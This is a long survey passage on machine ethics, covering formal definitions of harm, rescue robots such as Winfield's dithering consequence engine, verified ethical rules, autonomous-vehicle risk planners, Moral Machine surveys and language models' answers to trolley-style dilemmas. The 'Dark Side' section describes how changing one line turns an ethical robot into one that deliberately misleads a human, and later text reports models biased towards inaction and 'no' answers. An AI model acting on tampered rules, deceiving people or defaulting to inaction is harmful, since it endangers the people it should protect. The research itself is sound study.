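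People sometimes give small probabilities too little weight and sometimes too much. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, many Americans drove instead of flying, and the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer found that road deaths rose as a result. The direction of the error matters when a policy can either harm one known person for certain or give each of a thousand people a one-in-a-thousand chance of the same harm. The expected harm is equal, so underweighting small probabilities makes spreading the risk look better, and overweighting them makes harming the one person look better.

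Beckers and colleagues use the same idea to explain a puzzle from Alastair Norcross. The puzzle involves three events: one person's premature death, five million moderate headaches, and five million people each running a one-in-a-million risk of death. Most people think the death is worse than the headaches. They also seem to think the headaches are worse than the risk, since they would let five million people drive to a pharmacy for a painkiller at that risk. But if the risk came from poisonous gas drifting over a city, they would think it worse than a single death. Each event then seems worse than the next, and the last seems worse than the first.

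Beckers and colleagues argue that there is no circle, because people treat the risk of driving as zero and exaggerate the risk from the gas. This is plausible as psychology, but about five people would die in either case, and Norcross could answer that a designer should correct the mistake instead of copying it. Beckers and colleagues suggest that treating the two risks differently may be partly justified, because people value being able to drive whenever they like and get nothing from living near a source of poison. That would be a reason to count the benefits of driving, which a designer could do without changing any probabilities.

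Weights do not help compare the headaches with the death, since all the headaches are certain. If a headache is a millionth as bad as a death, five million of them add up to five deaths. To address this, Beckers and colleagues add a penalty for concentrated harm. The designer lists in advance the groups that a policy must not single out, which can include individuals. If the average harm in any listed group exceeds the average for everyone by more than β, the policy's total goes up by a penalty α.

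They mean this to cover both Norcross's single victim and a neighbourhood ruined by a new road. With α set at 10, the one death counts as 11 and outweighs the five million headaches, but twelve million headaches would still outweigh the death. A fixed penalty only raises the number of headaches needed to outweigh the death, whereas limited aggregation leaves headaches out of the comparison.

### Who is harmed in the burning store

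In the original fire, survival again counts as 1 and death as 0. Suppose the default is what would happen to a trapped person if no robot came, which is death. No outcome can be worse than that, so the robot harms no one whichever room it chooses, or even if it stays in the car park.

If the default is safety, anyone who dies is worse off than the default, and the robot has harmed them if another action would have saved them. When the robot goes to Room B, Ana dies, and there is a 90% chance that going to Room A would have saved her, so her expected harm is 0.9. If the rescue in Room B fails, Ben and Carla die too, but no other action would have saved them, so the robot has not harmed them.

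| The robot's action | Harm to Ana | Harm to Ben | Harm to Carla | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goes to Room A | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| Goes to Room B | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Does nothing | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 2.1 |

Room B does the least harm. But each total is 2.1 minus the average number of people saved. With this default, then, minimising harm is the same as maximising survivors, and "do no harm" does not give a designer an alternative to the utilitarian sum.

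The penalty for concentrated harm can reverse the result, depending on the value of β, which the theory does not settle. In Room B's row, Ana's harm is 0.6 above the average of 0.3. In Room A's row, Ben and Carla are each only 0.2 above the average of 0.4. If β is 0.4 and the list of groups includes single individuals, only Room B is penalized, and any α above 0.3 sends the robot to Ana. If β is 0.1, every action is penalized and the robot chooses Room B again.

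The default can also differ from person to person. Suppose Ana's employer has promised her that a robot will come, while Ben and Carla broke in to steal solvents. A designer might give Ana a default of safety and the intruders a default of death. Going to Room A then causes no harm and going to Room B causes a harm of 0.9, so the robot saves Ana, and would still do so if there were fifty intruders in Room B. Many people would find that appalling, but nothing in the model would flag it as wrong.

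Even "leave people as they are" is ambiguous as a default. Beckers and colleagues use everyone's current state of health as the default to explain why a hospital may not kill a visitor for organs. In the fire door case, Ben and Carla are alive now but will soon die if the door stays open. If their default is being alive, leaving the door open harms two people and shutting it harms one. If it is the death they are heading for, leaving the door open harms nobody.

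Relatives outside the store raise a further problem. Beckers and colleagues describe an agent who must choose which of two children will live. Suppose a father has one child in each room and the robot can save only one. Losing either would be equally terrible for him, and his default is that both survive. When the robot saves one child, the definition lets us hold that child's survival fixed and imagine that the robot went to the other room and saved the other child too. The robot has therefore strictly harmed the father, whichever child it saves, even though it could not have spared him the loss of a child.

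The formal work is still useful. With it, an engineer and a lawyer can see exactly where they disagree, and a manufacturer cannot call a robot harmless without naming the default it used. Choosing that default is the moral decision, and someone has to make it before the formulas can be applied. When Ana's family say that the robot harmed her by going to Room B, they are claiming that she was entitled to expect a rescue. That claim would depend on what her employer promised and what the workers had agreed to, and the formulas include neither.

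## Robots and simulated agents built to choose

A machine that acts on a definition of harm has to predict how each possible action would affect the people around it, then choose one in time to act. Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues (2020), in *Implementations in Machine Ethics*, found 49 papers describing 48 machines with some ethical theory built in. Dennis and Fisher (2018), in *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning*, trace the field back to Ronald Arkin's laboratory at Georgia Tech, which wrote software to supervise autonomous weapons. The software blocked any lethal action that broke the laws of war and searched the permitted attacks for the one most likely to destroy the target with the least damage to anything else. Arkin's team tested it on scenarios that supplied the facts about each target in advance.

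A robot that reacts to moving people within seconds has other difficulties, which engineers at the Bristol Robotics Laboratory ran into in 2014.

### A robot that kept changing its target

*Towards an Ethical Robot* (Winfield, Blum and Liu, 2014) describes a small wheeled robot that had to cross an arena with a virtual hole in the floor. A second robot, standing in for a human, could not detect the hole and headed straight for it. Every half second, a program called a consequence engine simulated about 30 actions the first robot could take, predicted what would happen to both robots over the next ten seconds, and scored the danger to each. In the paper's simplified example, a score of 0 means safe, 4 means a low-speed collision and 10 means falling into the hole.

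| The robot's action | Danger to the robot | Danger to the human |
|---|---|---|
| Turn left | 0 | 10 |
| Go straight ahead | 10 | 10 |
| Turn right, into the human's path | 4 | 4 |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 |

If the human is equally safe whatever the robot does, the robot picks an action that is safe for itself. Otherwise it picks the action that is least dangerous for the human. Here it turns right and bumps into the human, because the collision has a danger rating of 4 and the fall has a rating of 10. Like utilitarianism, the rule uses the same scale for a collision the robot causes and a fall it merely allows.

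Alone in the arena, the robot avoided the hole every time. When one stand-in was present, the robot rescued it every time. The team then added a second stand-in, at the same distance from the hole as the first. In 33 runs, the robot rescued one of them 16 times, both 3 times and neither 14 times.

In a blog post with the same title, Winfield (2014) writes that the robot clearly had time to rescue one of the two stand-ins. The videos showed that it sometimes "dithers", setting off towards one stand-in, turning towards the other and reaching neither in time. It rescued 22 stand-ins in total, but would have rescued at least 33 if it had kept to its first target in every run.

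The robot had no record of which rescue it had begun. The program ranked the actions again every half second, and when the two stand-ins were in nearly equal danger, a small movement could reverse the ranking. The successes depended heavily on chance, because slight differences in starting time and position sometimes made one danger appear first.

Even Taurek, who thought a rescuer may save either group, held that nobody may be left to die needlessly. Tossing a coin would have helped only if the robot remembered the result, since a new toss every half second would also have sent it back and forth. A reader of Winfield's post quoted a passage from Asimov's novel *The Robots of Dawn* in which a robot facing two equal misfortunes chooses at random and then sticks to its choice.

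Winfield left out a tie-breaking rule partly because he thought ethicists should decide on one. That is a good reason not to program a preference for, say, children over adults. But a rule that the robot finish the rescue it has started favours neither victim, and it would probably have saved more victims. Deciding when the robot should abandon a rescue is harder. If it is on its way to Ana and learns that twenty people are in Room B, it should presumably turn round, so someone has to decide how much better the alternative must be.

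A robot in the burning store could fail in the same way without an exact tie. The two rooms offer the same average number of survivors when the chance of success in Room B is 45%. If the robot's estimate wavered between 40% and 50% in the smoke, it might turn round repeatedly until it was too late to save anyone.

*An architecture for ethical robots inspired by the simulation theory of cognition* (Vanderelst and Winfield, 2017) describes a later design in which the ethical software overrides the robot's current plan only if the best option scores at least 0.2 more than the next best. This threshold prevents pointless switching. But if two people were in equal danger, neither rescue would outscore the other by 0.2, so the robot might carry on with its errand and save nobody. Vanderelst and Winfield tested the design with only one stand-in for a person.

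### Proving what a rule will do

Model checking explores every state that a program can reach, so it can come closer than thirty-three runs to showing what a robot would do in every possible situation. Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015), in *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, rewrote the consequence engine in a form a model checker could examine.

Their version orders harms first by victim and then by severity. For each action, it adds up the severity of the harms to humans and keeps only the actions with the lowest total. Among those, it keeps the ones with the lowest total for robots. No amount of damage to robots can therefore outweigh the slightest harm to a human, but harms to different humans add up. With the scores from the earlier example, three people knocked over (12) are worse than one person in the hole (10). Anyone who thinks that no number of headaches could outweigh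 a death may similarly doubt that harms to different people should be added up this way.

The first test used a simulated grid of 25 squares with a hole in the middle. At each step, each of two humans had a 50% chance of moving towards the hole. Dennis and colleagues proved that the robot always reached its goal. They also proved that if it detected a human in danger and had a safe path to them, that human never fell. They could not prove that nobody ever fell, because the hole sometimes lay between the robot and the human.

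One of the humans never fell, and the other fell in about 72% of cases, although nothing in the ethical rule favoured the first. Before anyone was in danger, the robot had moved to the safe corner nearest its goal, and from there the hole blocked its way to the second human. The robot's errand had determined who would survive, much as energy use did for Scheutz's imaginary robot, and an inspector who read only the ethical rule would have missed the errand's influence.

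In the second test, the engine had to choose between four unnamed actions. Each could lead to any combination of four outcomes: a human falls, the robot falls, a human is in a collision, or the robot is in one. That makes 65,536 possible situations. Dennis and colleagues proved that the engine selects an action that leads to a human falling into the hole only if every other action would too.

The proof gives a stronger guarantee than any number of trials could, but it covers only the choice between predicted outcomes. If the simulator wrongly predicts that a human will stop, the engine can choose exactly as proved and the human can still fall. Dennis and Fisher explain that verification involved converting the original robot's numerical scores into logic, so the proof applies to the rewritten program.

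Dennis and colleagues acknowledge that the design has further limits. It can't let a robot come slightly too close to someone, even when that would save the robot from destruction. It also looks only one action ahead, so it could lead the robot into a position where every remaining action is bad.

### One changed line

Vanderelst and Winfield's 2017 robots were walking humanoids about 60 cm tall, programmed to follow Asimov's three laws in order of priority. A robot considered only the human's safety unless it predicted that safety to be above a set level, in which case it considered its orders and its own safety.

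In four experiments, the robot avoided a dangerous spot when it had no orders but went there when ordered to. It blocked the path of a stand-in heading for danger, even when ordered to go elsewhere, and then carried out the order. It could walk more than twice as fast as the stand-in, an advantage that a rescue robot might not have.

*The Dark Side of Ethical Robots* (Vanderelst and Winfield, 2018) adapts an earlier design to a guessing game. A stand-in for a human walks towards one of two buttons without information about which is correct. The robot has that information and can go to a button itself, point to one or do nothing. Changing the single line of code that sets the score the robot maximises produced three kinds of behaviour.

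| What the robot maximises | What it did |
|---|---|
| The human's outcome | Pointed to the correct button if the human was heading for the wrong one |
| Its own outcome | Went to the correct button itself, even if this blocked the human |
| The negative of the human's outcome | Pointed to the wrong button if the human was heading for the correct one |

In the burning store, the same change would reverse the utilitarian score by putting a minus sign in front of it, so the robot would do nothing and let all three workers die.

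Vanderelst and Winfield conclude that the risk of tampering raises serious doubts about building ethical decisions into safety-critical machines such as driverless cars. Encrypting the rules or checking them against a secure server might help, but they doubt this would stop a determined attacker.

Leaving the rules out would not remove the danger, because a car has to predict where pedestrians will go just to avoid hitting them, and an attacker could misuse those predictions too. Vanderelst and Winfield accept that a car without the rules is also vulnerable, but think it would be harder to turn into a weapon than one whose behaviour depends on a few explicit rules. They may be right, but hiding or removing the rules would also make the car harder for an inspector to check.

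### Dividing risk between road users

Most driving decisions involve small risks to several people, such as how much room to leave a cyclist when overtaking. *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2022) presents a planner that distributes these risks.

The planner generates many possible paths for the car. For each path, it estimates every road user's risk by multiplying the probability of a collision by the harm it would cause. Harm runs from 0 to 1 and depends on the speeds and masses involved, the angle of impact, and whether the person is inside a vehicle. Geisslinger and colleagues fitted this scale to the probability of serious injury in American crash records. They deliberately left out age and gender, and did not decide whether death is worse than a lifelong disability.

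The planner chooses among paths that stay within a maximum acceptable risk, taking the one that scores best on risk, travel time and comfort combined. If every path exceeds that maximum, it compares them on risk alone, so travel time does not affect who gets hurt in an emergency.

The risk cost combines four terms:

J = w₁(B − R) + w₂E + w₃M

| Term | What it measures | Closest idea in ethics |
|---|---|---|
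| B, total risk | The average risk to all road users | The utilitarian sum |
| E, equality | The average difference in risk between two road users | Giving people equal chances |
| M, worst-off | The greatest harm anyone might suffer, however unlikely | The strongest complaint after the event |
| R, responsibility | A reduction for people who help to create the danger | Different entitlements, like the intruders' lower default utility |

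Almost any trip could kill someone, so a planner that considered only M would hardly let the car move. Fried made a similar objection to judging risks by the complaints people would have afterwards. Geisslinger and colleagues soften the term by raising the harm to a power of at least one. With a power of two, a harm of 0.5 counts as 0.25. The worst-off term counts only the person who might suffer the greatest harm, but the average still includes every road user's risk, however small, so the planner as a whole has no equivalent of limited aggregation.

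The weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ determine how much each idea counts. Geisslinger and colleagues leave the choice of weights to society, but set them all equal in their simulations. Suppose the weights are also equal in the burning store, each worker's risk is their chance of death, and nobody is responsible for the fire.

| The robot's action | Average risk | Inequality | Worst possible harm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
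| Goes to Room A | 0.7 | 0.6 | 1 | 2.3 |
| Goes to Room B | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1 | 2.0 |
| Does nothing | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2.0 |

Doing nothing ties with going to Room B because all three people would certainly die, which is a perfectly equal outcome. If equality had any more weight, the robot would stay outside. This illustrates what philosophers call the levelling-down objection, that equality alone can favour making some people worse off without helping anyone.

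The result also depends on which people the planner includes in the comparison. If it includes one firefighter standing safely outside, Room B scores 1.95 and doing nothing scores 2.25, so the robot goes in, even though none of the robot's actions affects the firefighter. Such an extreme case will rarely arise in traffic, but the planner's designers still have to decide which bystanders to include.

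The responsibility term can also affect innocent people. Suppose Ben started the fire, so the designer counts his risk at half its value. Saving him then counts as half a rescue, and Room B offers 0.9 (0.6 × 1.5), the same as Room A. Carla loses the advantage of being in the larger group because of something Ben did.

On the road, the planner would assign responsibility for breaking traffic rules, for driving a heavy vehicle, and for having more room to avoid the collision. Geisslinger and colleagues admit that the planner couldn't distinguish a pedestrian who runs into the road carelessly from one running for their life.

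The tests compared the ethical planner with a selfish one that minimised only the car's own risk and a standard one that ignored risk. They covered 2,000 simulated scenarios, some from recordings of real traffic and others designed to be dangerous. Among the 100 highest risks for each group, the ethical planner left pedestrians and cyclists at much lower risk than the selfish one did, with only a small increase for the car. The difference was less clear in the few simulated accidents. The two planners caused similar amounts of harm to other road users as a whole.

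The simulated road users did not react to the car, so Geisslinger and colleagues left responsibility out of the evaluation. The Technical University of Munich (TUM, 2023) announced that tests on real streets would follow with a research vehicle called EDGAR.

### Rankings and agents that learn

In the planner, a large enough gain on one term can make up for a loss on another. *MoralityGym* (Rosen, Singh and colleagues, 2026) ranks moral norms instead, so a lower norm matters only when the options do about equally well on the higher ones. Its benchmark contains 98 variations on the trolley problem. A simulated robot tries to cross a grid to a goal while trolleys run towards humans, animals or other robots. The robot can pull levers or push others, and in some tasks it can sacrifice itself.

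The simplest ranking puts minimising the number of humans harmed first, then animals, then robots. Another puts avoiding direct harm to a human, such as by pushing someone in front of a trolley, above minimising the number harmed, so that not doing harm takes priority over preventing it.

Rosen and colleagues turn a ranking into a single score by giving the norms very unequal weights. In their main example, the weights are 1 for robots, 200 for animals and 20,200 for humans. Avoiding 1% of the possible harm to humans is therefore worth 202 points, slightly more than the 201 points for avoiding all harm to animals and robots.

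In the burning store, the site dog would then affect the choice only if the average numbers of survivors in the two rooms differed by less than about 0.03. No number of guard dogs could outweigh Ben and Carla, although twelve were enough to do so in the earlier welfare calculation.

Rosen and colleagues defend the ranking partly by arguing that human welfare is more complex than animal welfare. That may justify giving a human more weight, but a utilitarian would still let enough animals outweigh one human. They also cite evidence that people consider harm to humans the most serious, which describes a common priority without justifying it.

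A strict ranking also handles probabilities badly. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) describes a delivery robot that could rescue a drowning person, but a bystander is blocking the bridge. Intuitions about the case depend on how likely the robot is to knock the bystander off, how badly the fall would hurt them, and whether the robot could still reach the drowning person in time.

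Suppose the robot's ranking has only two norms: avoid direct harm (weight 200) and minimise the number harmed (weight 1). A 1% chance of injuring the bystander then subtracts 2 points, while a certain rescue adds at most 1. Under this ranking, the robot should let the person drown, even if the worst injury the bystander could suffer was a sprained ankle.

The agents in MoralityGym learned by reinforcement learning, or trial and error guided by rewards. The table gives their scores, out of 1, in three of the tasks. The standard switch case uses the ranking that puts the number of humans harmed first. The other two tasks use rankings that put avoiding direct harm first.

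| How the agent chose | Standard switch case | Standard push case | Push or switch, with self-sacrifice possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for reaching the goal only | 0.037 | 0.520 | 0.192 |
| Same reward, minus penalties for breaking norms | 0.935 | 0.889 | 0.996 |
| Limit on violations, first algorithm | 0.890 | 0.764 | 0.849 |
| Limit on violations, second algorithm | 0.024 | 0.520 | 0.625 |
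| At random | 0.297 | 0.508 | 0.955 |

Rosen and colleagues report 14 combinations of task and ranking. The agent with penalties did best in all of them, which is not very surprising because its penalties came from the same ranking as the test. The agent that learned only to reach its goal scored lower than random choice in 12, presumably because a random agent sometimes pulls a useful lever by accident. More worryingly, one of the two algorithms designed to keep violations below a limit scored lower than random choice in 13.

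Rosen and colleagues also recognise that a strict ranking can't represent dilemmas in which two norms have equal force. Such dilemmas would need a further rule, as the case of the two stand-ins at the hole did.

### Search and rescue in simulation

A rescue robot usually has an assignment, which can conflict with helping people it finds along the way. In *Moral Rebel Agents*, Muñoz-Avila, Aha and Rizzo (2026) simulated a rescue vehicle on a grid with hazardous squares, where each victim had a deadline for rescue. In their main example, a user sends the vehicle to John, and on the way it detects Sheila.

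The utilitarian agent turns aside to help Sheila and misses John's deadline, so John dies. A second agent follows the same rule but refuses to enter hazardous squares, and John dies again. A "dutiful" agent turns aside only if it can still reach John in time, so it leaves Sheila, rescues John and then rescues a third victim, Max. In the full experiments, the dutiful agent kept a high success rate with its assigned victims and also rescued others.

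This is weaker evidence against utilitarianism than it seems. The utilitarian agent compares its present situation with the one just after picking up Sheila, so it can overlook a death that comes later. A utilitarian agent that planned the whole trip would count John's death and the chance to save Max. The dutiful rule may still be useful for a machine that cannot predict far ahead. It also protects someone like Ana if the robot is already carrying her when the odds in Room B improve.

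Other recent tests put a general-purpose AI model in control of the robot. *FireGround* (Zu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) simulates house fires in which such models direct four-legged robots. Some robots can put out fires, others can give civilians protective masks, and both kinds can lead people to safety. The fire keeps spreading while the model computes its next action.

Civilians lose health faster the longer they have been exposed and the closer they are to the flames. At a fixed distance, someone exposed for twice as long loses about four times as much health, so the same delay does more harm to a person who has already been exposed for longer. Putting out a nearby fire first reduces the civilian's exposure but delays the escape. The instructions give civilians priority over property, but the model still has to decide the order of actions. Unlike Winfield's robot, it keeps a record of its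 recent decisions.

In several of the tasks, models did worse when they had to rely on camera images instead of an accurate list of objects and people. Exploring more of the house did not consistently improve results, and extra robots helped only in some tasks. For a robot in smoke, these problems may matter more than how it adds up harms to different people, because it can't give proper weight to someone it hasn't noticed.

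*Chemist Eye* (2025) tested two much smaller models that moved laboratory robots away from accidents and fires on a map. With enough context in the prompt, the models succeeded in at least nine of ten fire trials. Without it, they sometimes moved robots close to a possible fire. The researchers concluded that these models could alert people to danger but were not ready to make safety decisions alone. Both models are now much less capable than the best available, though the larger models in FireGround still had trouble with images.

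Finding people and choosing between them are separate abilities, so a robot could choose well in a written scenario and still fail to find the people involved. *Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients* (2026) focuses on the choice and supplies the facts. In one scenario, a hotel robot in a smoke-filled building must clear a corridor for either three guests in wheelchairs or one. In another, a robot has a single respirator for two students trapped with toxic fumes, one in their twenties and the other in their seventies.

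### What it means to pass

The philosopher Rebecca Reilly-Cooper, quoted in Robohub's *How ethical is your ethical robot?* (2015), read the paper on Winfield's robot and agreed that the robot was ethical in a limited sense. In her view, almost any plausible moral theory gives some importance to consequences, so the robot can take account of one kind of moral consideration. She distinguished this from the much stronger claim that it chooses the right action all things considered.

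A benchmark score has the same limit, because it measures agreement with a standard that someone has chosen. In the MoralityGym task that combines pushing, switching and self-sacrifice, the same random agent scored 0.955 under one ranking and 0.797 under another.

Running a rule on a robot or in a simulation can still give a designer reason to reject it. Few people who wanted to treat two victims equally would accept a robot that turned back and forth until it was too late to save either, or one whose errand always put the same person out of reach. But rules that work as intended can lead to different choices. A model checker could prove that one robot always goes to Room A and another to Room B, and neither proof would give the people left behind a reason to accept the choice.

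## How people and language models choose whom to save

A model checker can prove that a robot always goes to Room A, but the robot's makers still have to decide whether they want it to. They could ask the public, as psychologists have done on a vast scale, mostly with dilemmas about driverless cars. Researchers now put the same dilemmas to language models, which generate text and can also direct robots.

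### Cars that people praise but would not buy

*The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, 2016) reports six online surveys of Americans conducted in 2015. In the first, 182 people considered a driverless car that must either kill its only passenger or run over ten pedestrians, and 76% thought it more moral to sacrifice the passenger. In the second, only 23% supported sacrificing the passenger to save one pedestrian, but support rose with the number of people saved.

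Participants in the third survey rated how likely they were to buy different cars, on a scale up to 100. The median was 50 for a car that always protected its passengers. When participants imagined themselves and a relative as the victims, the median for a car that minimised deaths was 19. In the fourth survey, participants divided 100 points among several programs. The program that kills its passenger to save ten people received a median of 50 points for morality and 50 for use in other people's cars, but only 33 as a program to buy.

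Bonnefon and colleagues call this a social dilemma. Suppose every such crash must kill either one passenger or ten pedestrians, and each of us is equally likely to be any of the eleven. If all cars minimise deaths, each person in a crash has a one-in-eleven chance of dying, compared with ten in eleven if all cars protect their passengers. But a buyer controls only one car, and is safer in one that protects its passengers, whatever everyone else drives.

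The participants' answers may be consistent. Parfit accepted that David is permitted to keep a drug that five strangers need, and a buyer could claim a similar permission to put their own life first. But the permission probably doesn't cover the buyer, because David only withholds help, while the buyer pays in advance for a car that will run people over.

A government could remove the dilemma by requiring every car to minimise deaths. Participants disliked this idea, and in the sixth survey their median likelihood of buying a car fell from 59 without such regulation to 21 with it. Bonnefon and colleagues therefore warn that the requirement could lead to more deaths by delaying the adoption of safer cars. If driverless cars prevented 10,000 deaths a year and the sacrifice rule prevented ten more, the rule would take a thousand years to make up for a one-year delay. However, participants were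 paid 25 cents for their opinions about cars that nobody could yet buy, and Bonnefon and colleagues caution that public sentiment may change.

People also favour the position they imagine themselves in. In an experiment from *Self-protective and self-sacrificing preferences of pedestrians and passengers in moral dilemmas*, participants who took the pedestrian's perspective were the most willing to sacrifice the passenger, and those who took the passenger's were the least. Adding pedestrians made every group more willing, but those who imagined being the passenger were still less willing than the others when pedestrians most outnumbered passengers. *Human decision-making biases in the moral dilemmas of autonomous vehicles*, which reports seven studies with more than 12,000 decisions from the United States and Denmark, found a similar bias. Because these preferences depend on the position people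 imagine, they are weak support for a rule that has to cover everyone on the road.

Most of these scenarios make death certain. De Melo, Marsella and Gratch (2021) studied a case closer to the burning store in *Risk of Injury in Moral Dilemmas With Autonomous Vehicles*. They varied the risk of injury and had people program their own cars to save either the driver or five pedestrians. Most people chose the pedestrians, but how many did so depended on the risks.

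### The Moral Machine

*The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) is the largest study of this kind. It collected 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories through a website that opened in 2016. In a typical scenario, a driverless car's brakes fail, and the car can either stay on course and kill one group or swerve and kill another. The visitor clicks on the outcome they prefer. Each group has one to five characters, who may differ in species, age, sex, fitness and social status. The website also varied whether the victims were passengers or pedestrians, whether the pedestrians were crossing legally, and which group would die if the car stayed on course.

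Because so many features varied at once, Awad and colleagues used conjoint analysis to estimate the effect of each feature averaged over all the others. Each effect is a difference between two probabilities. For age it was 0.49, so visitors were 49 percentage points more likely to spare young characters than old ones. In a choice between a young group and an old one, this corresponds to a split of about three to one in favor of the young.

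The three strongest preferences were for sparing humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. Awad and colleagues found weaker but clear preferences for women, fit people and people of high social status. Despite the general preference for humans, visitors were less likely to spare a criminal than a dog when characters appeared alone.

Countries fell into three broad clusters. The preference for the young was much weaker in an "Eastern" cluster, which includes Japan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia, than in a mostly Latin American "Southern" cluster. The Southern cluster had a weaker preference for humans over pets. Visitors from individualistic cultures favoured the larger group more strongly, and visitors from poorer countries with weaker institutions were more tolerant of people who crossed the road illegally.

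In countries with greater economic inequality, visitors also gave more priority to characters of high status. A carmaker that followed local opinion would therefore protect poor people least in the most unequal countries. Awad and colleagues argue that policymakers should know what the public prefers but need not adopt it. They add that a government that follows the German ethics commission's proposal not to favour children must be ready to explain that decision after a child dies.

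The website's visitors chose to take part, so even 39.61 million decisions do not make a representative sample. Awad and colleagues also acknowledge that the scenarios assume perfect knowledge of who everyone is and what will happen to them. Averages can also hide what most people want. If 40% of visitors always spare women and the other 60% spare men in 55% of cases, women survive in 67% of all cases (40% plus 45% of 60%). The analysis then shows a strong preference for women, although most visitors slightly prefer to spare men.

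### Offering equal treatment

Visitors to the Moral Machine could not say directly that a feature such as sex should be ignored. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, tested whether this mattered with 2,352 people in the United States and Britain. One group had to choose which victims a car should kill, and their answers resembled those of Moral Machine visitors, with 87.7% saving women over men. The other group could also choose to treat both sets of victims equally, and 97.9% did so when asked about men and women.

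In another study, 89.9% of participants preferred a car that considered only features of the situation, such as how many people were in danger, to one that also considered age, gender and status. Bigman and Gray argue that if the Moral Machine had made people choose between black and white victims, the results might have revealed a racial bias, but this would not mean that people want to share the road with cars programmed to act on that bias.

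In their *Reply to: Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues object to the wording of Bigman and Gray's main study, in which the first two options mention killing but the third mentions only treating lives equally. "Indiscriminately kill children and elderly people" would describe the same policy but attract fewer supporters. Bigman and Gray had partly anticipated this objection with a second study whose third option mentioned killing. Equality remained popular, but on half of the questions the share of people choosing it fell by 16 to 27 percentage points.

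The reply also presents unpublished data from the original website. After their 13 decisions, 585,531 visitors used sliders to show how much each feature should matter, with the middle position treating both sides equally. The preferences for humans, larger groups, the young and people crossing legally remained strong. Equality was the most common answer for sex and fitness, where the original preferences had been weak. Social status was the only feature with a clear reversal. Visitors had favoured high-status characters in the scenarios but chose equality on the slider. This evidence is useful, but the sliders started at positions estimated from each visitor's earlier choices, which may have influenced the answers.

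A car that can save only one person also needs more than an instruction to treat people equally. In *Impartiality Preferences in Sacrificial Moral Dilemmas Involving Autonomous Vehicles*, Paulo, Kirchmair and Bigman (2025) separate impartiality, which means ignoring the victims' personal characteristics, from the rule that then picks an action. They gave 102 people nine dilemmas. In each, participants could favour one victim or choose one of three impartial rules: staying on course, choosing at random, or alternating between the two kinds of victim from one crash to the next.

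Participants chose the impartial option 68% of the time. They chose it most often when it meant staying on course (76%), and less often when it meant choosing at random (67%) or alternating (61%). The table compares their answers with those in Bigman and Gray's second study.

| Difference between the victims | Chose to ignore it, Bigman and Gray | Chose an impartial rule, Paulo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
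| Gender | 92.6% | 89.5% |
| Social status | 84.7% | 73.5% |
| Age | 61.1% | 41.2% |

Support for ignoring gender hardly depends on the method. For age, a majority becomes a minority once people have to accept a definite rule, so it is unclear whether the public wants cars to save children or to ignore age. The sample of 102 is small, and Paulo and colleagues warn that the different wordings make the age results hard to compare.

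Their most popular rule would work badly in a rescue. A car that stays on course kills one person instead of another, but a rescue robot that does nothing lets Ana, Ben and Carla all die. Paulo and colleagues describe a similar road case, in which a car will kill a mother and her child unless it swerves towards one of them. They suggest combining rules, so that the car first rules out killing both and then picks at random between the other two options. *Trolleys, crashes, and perception* cites another survey in which people preferred a car to brake and stay in its lane even when a different action would do more good. A designer would have to ask people about rescues before applying this preference to rescue robots.

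### Sparing animals and robots

Participants in the Moral Machine preferred saving humans to saving pets, but this does not show how many animals people think would outweigh one human. *Children Prioritize Humans Over Animals Less Than Adults Do* reports two experiments in which a total of 622 participants chose between saving humans and saving dogs or pigs. Almost all the adults chose to save one human over even 100 dogs or pigs.

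On the welfare estimates used for the site dog, 100 dogs would lose the equivalent of 416 human years, more than the 400 years lost by ten workers with 40 years left each. The adults evidently weren't adding up welfare in this way. They may have thought that losses to animals, however many, cannot outweigh a human life, or they may have favoured their own species.

Children aged five to nine answered differently from adults. In the first experiment, a choice between two sinking boats according to the Association for Psychological Science, 35% of children saved one human over one dog and 28% saved the dog. Many children saved several dogs over one human. Children valued pigs less than dogs, but a majority saved ten pigs over one human. This difference might mean that people learn a prejudice as they grow up, or that they come to understand what a human life involves, but the experiments don't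 show which explanation is right.

People judge differently when saving others requires causing a death than when they only choose whom to rescue. According to Faunalytics' *How People Value The Lives Of Animals Relative To Humans*, participants in one set of experiments thought it more permissible to harm pigs than humans for the sake of a larger group, whichever species would be saved. They objected especially to harming humans to save pigs. *Are the folk utilitarian about animals?* argues from such evidence that people do not simply add up welfare when animals are involved, because they also object to harming an animal for the greater good, though much less strongly than to harming a human. If so, ordinary opinion does not match the restricted deontology described earlier, which gives animals no protection from being sacrificed for greater total welfare.

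Some people would hesitate to destroy a robot to save a human. *Whether to Save a Robot or a Human* discusses an experiment in which participants became less willing to sacrifice a robot when they attributed feelings to it. The robot only had to seem to have feelings, so a manufacturer could make a fire crew similarly reluctant by giving a robot a sympathetic design. The result is evidence of how people react to robots, but it doesn't settle whether any robot has moral status.

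### Language models on the same dilemmas

*The moral machine experiment on large language models* (Takemoto, 2024) presented Moral Machine scenarios to four language models. Like people, the models generally favoured humans over pets and larger groups over smaller ones, but their preferences tended to be more rigid. Ahmad and Takemoto (2025) repeated the test with 52 models. The commercial models and the larger open ones came fairly close to human preferences, although newer versions were not consistently closer than older ones.

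Rigidity matters when the same software runs in many machines. When people chose between saving the young and saving the old, they saved the old about a quarter of the time. If every car used a model that always matched the majority's choice, the old would never be saved in such cases, and deaths would be distributed very differently than under people's own choices.

Wording can also change a model's answer in ways that it does not change a person's. Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, compared models with Americans on a range of moral dilemmas. The models favoured inaction more strongly than the people did, and most of them also leaned towards answering "no", whatever the question. Such a model might answer "no" when asked whether to shut the fire door, and "no" again when asked whether to leave it open. Cheung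 and colleagues compared models before and after the training that turns them into chatbots, and traced both biases to that training.

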